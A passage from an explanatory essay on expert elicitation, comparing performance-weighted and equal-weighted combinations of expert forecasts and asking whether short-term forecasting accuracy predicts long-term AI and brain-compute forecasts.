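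For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and scored them on the rest. They repeated this for every possible 80% subset and averaged the scores within each study. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about once in a thousand times.

However, the advantage of performance weights came entirely from narrower ranges. On the questions left out, they had about three quarters of the statistical accuracy of equal weights but twice the informativeness. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of accuracy small, since individual experts' scores often differ by several orders of magnitude. That is reasonable if the goal is a high combined score, but a forecaster who mainly fears overconfidence might still prefer equal weights.

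Earlier tests gave mixed results. Robert Clemen, who first asked how the method would do on new questions, removed one question at a time from 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

Cooke argues that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. He imagines two experts who put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%, and a coin that has landed on each side equally often. The experts get equal weight, so their combined forecast for tails is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one toss that landed tails, the first expert gets four times as much weight as the second, and the combined forecast for tails drops to 32%. The analyst then tests this lower forecast on the toss that was left out.

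The example relies on an exact tie. Across all the sequences a coin could produce, a left-out toss is no different from a new one, so the test is fair on average if it scores each toss separately. Cooke's method scores a whole set of questions together, which makes the size of any unfairness harder to judge.

Colson and Cooke also describe a study in which performance weights beat equal weights on the original questions but did worse on the questions left out, no matter how many questions were used to set the weights. Their results don't explain why, so an analyst should run the same test on each new panel.

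Performance weighting can also reduce a panel's forecast to that of a single expert. In 14 of the 33 studies, one version of the weighted forecast has exactly the same scores as the best expert, which suggests that this expert received all the weight. One of those panels had 21 members. Such a forecast may be accurate, but it no longer represents even the panel as a whole.

### The field's view or the best view

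A forecaster who wants to know the truth has good reason to accept this. If some experts demonstrably know more than others, weighting everyone equally wastes their extra knowledge. In the travel manager's office, one employee who had timed the drive could have corrected a mistake that a survey of every employee would have repeated.

Combining answers at all is questionable when experts disagree about how the world works. Suppose one expert thinks simple neuron models are enough and gives low, middle and high values of 10¹⁴, 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Another thinks every detail of the cell matters and gives 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²². Averaging the exponents at each level gives 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹, a range that both experts consider very unlikely to contain the true value.

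Averaging the two probability distributions avoids this problem. Half the probability stays around 10¹⁵ and half around 10²¹, so the combined range runs from about 10¹⁴ to 10²². Colson and Cooke report that the other shortcut, averaging the experts' low, middle and high values, often produces overconfident forecasts. In 18 of the 33 studies, those forecasts failed a standard test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level.

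Even the better method gives a misleading single number, an average exponent that is still 18. Morgan's advice to show the individual answers is most persuasive here. A forecaster can run the model once for each theory and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the disagreement matters more than any average. Morgan also warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to research. An experiment that showed how much detail a neuron model needs would settle more than a better way of combining opinions.

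Weighting experts by performance can't help decide between the two theories unless the seed questions bear on them. An expert may give excellent ranges for neurons' firing rates and still be wrong about dendrites. Seed questions can also give one school an advantage, for instance if they all concern electrical recordings that modellers use every day.

Weighting also cannot correct for leaving a school of thought off the panel. If every answer on the panel lies between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷, any weighted average will too, even if half the field would have said 10²¹. If the panel includes only one or two members of a school, the accuracy cut-off can remove them for stating narrow ranges, even though narrow ranges are not evidence of whether their theory is right. The analyst should therefore check which schools remain after the cut-off.

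### Does expertise predict accuracy?

Experts vary widely in how well they state their uncertainty. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. On average, the best expert's accuracy score was about 890,000 times the worst expert's. If ten experts were all perfectly accurate, chance alone would typically produce a ratio of about 17, which is far too small to explain the gap. The credentials that earn someone a place on a panel evidently don't guarantee good judgment about uncertainty.

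It is much harder to check whether skill on short-term questions carries over to questions about 2050 or 2100, because nobody knows those answers yet. Murphy and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity that found no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their long-term beliefs. This suggests that giving more weight to the accurate forecasters would not have moved the tournament's long-term forecasts much. It doesn't prove that short-term skill is useless for long-term forecasting.

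Murphy and colleagues found something similar among members of the public. They had accuracy records for 832 people on 24 questions about events less than six months away, such as share prices and temperatures. They split these people into a more accurate and a less accurate group of equal size and compared their forecasts about AI. The groups did not differ significantly on 50% of the forecasts. The more accurate group expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%. Skill at predicting share prices may have little to do with understanding AI, so seed questions about AI would be a better test.

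One way to find better test questions is to ask experts which near-term events would change their minds about the distant future. McCaslin and colleagues did this in interviews and turned the responses into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites.

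The most informative interview question due to resolve by 2030 scored only 3.55% of the maximum. The question is whether AI systems will deprive large numbers of people of money, voting rights, freedom of movement or other basic access. The estimates come from only eight people, who were already sceptical of the risk, but they give little reason to think that a few years of good forecasts could identify who is right about 2100.

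Expertise seems to help with some AI forecasts. For example, the tournament's experts beat its superforecasters at predicting the cost of training runs. But according to Murphy and colleagues, both groups in the tournament substantially underestimated AI progress. Choosing the more accurate group would have reduced the error on the cost question without removing the error the groups shared. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel should provide a better test because its members answer nearly all the same questions and can earn rewards for accuracy. Murphy and colleagues expect much more precise results once questions about 2027 and 2030 have answers.
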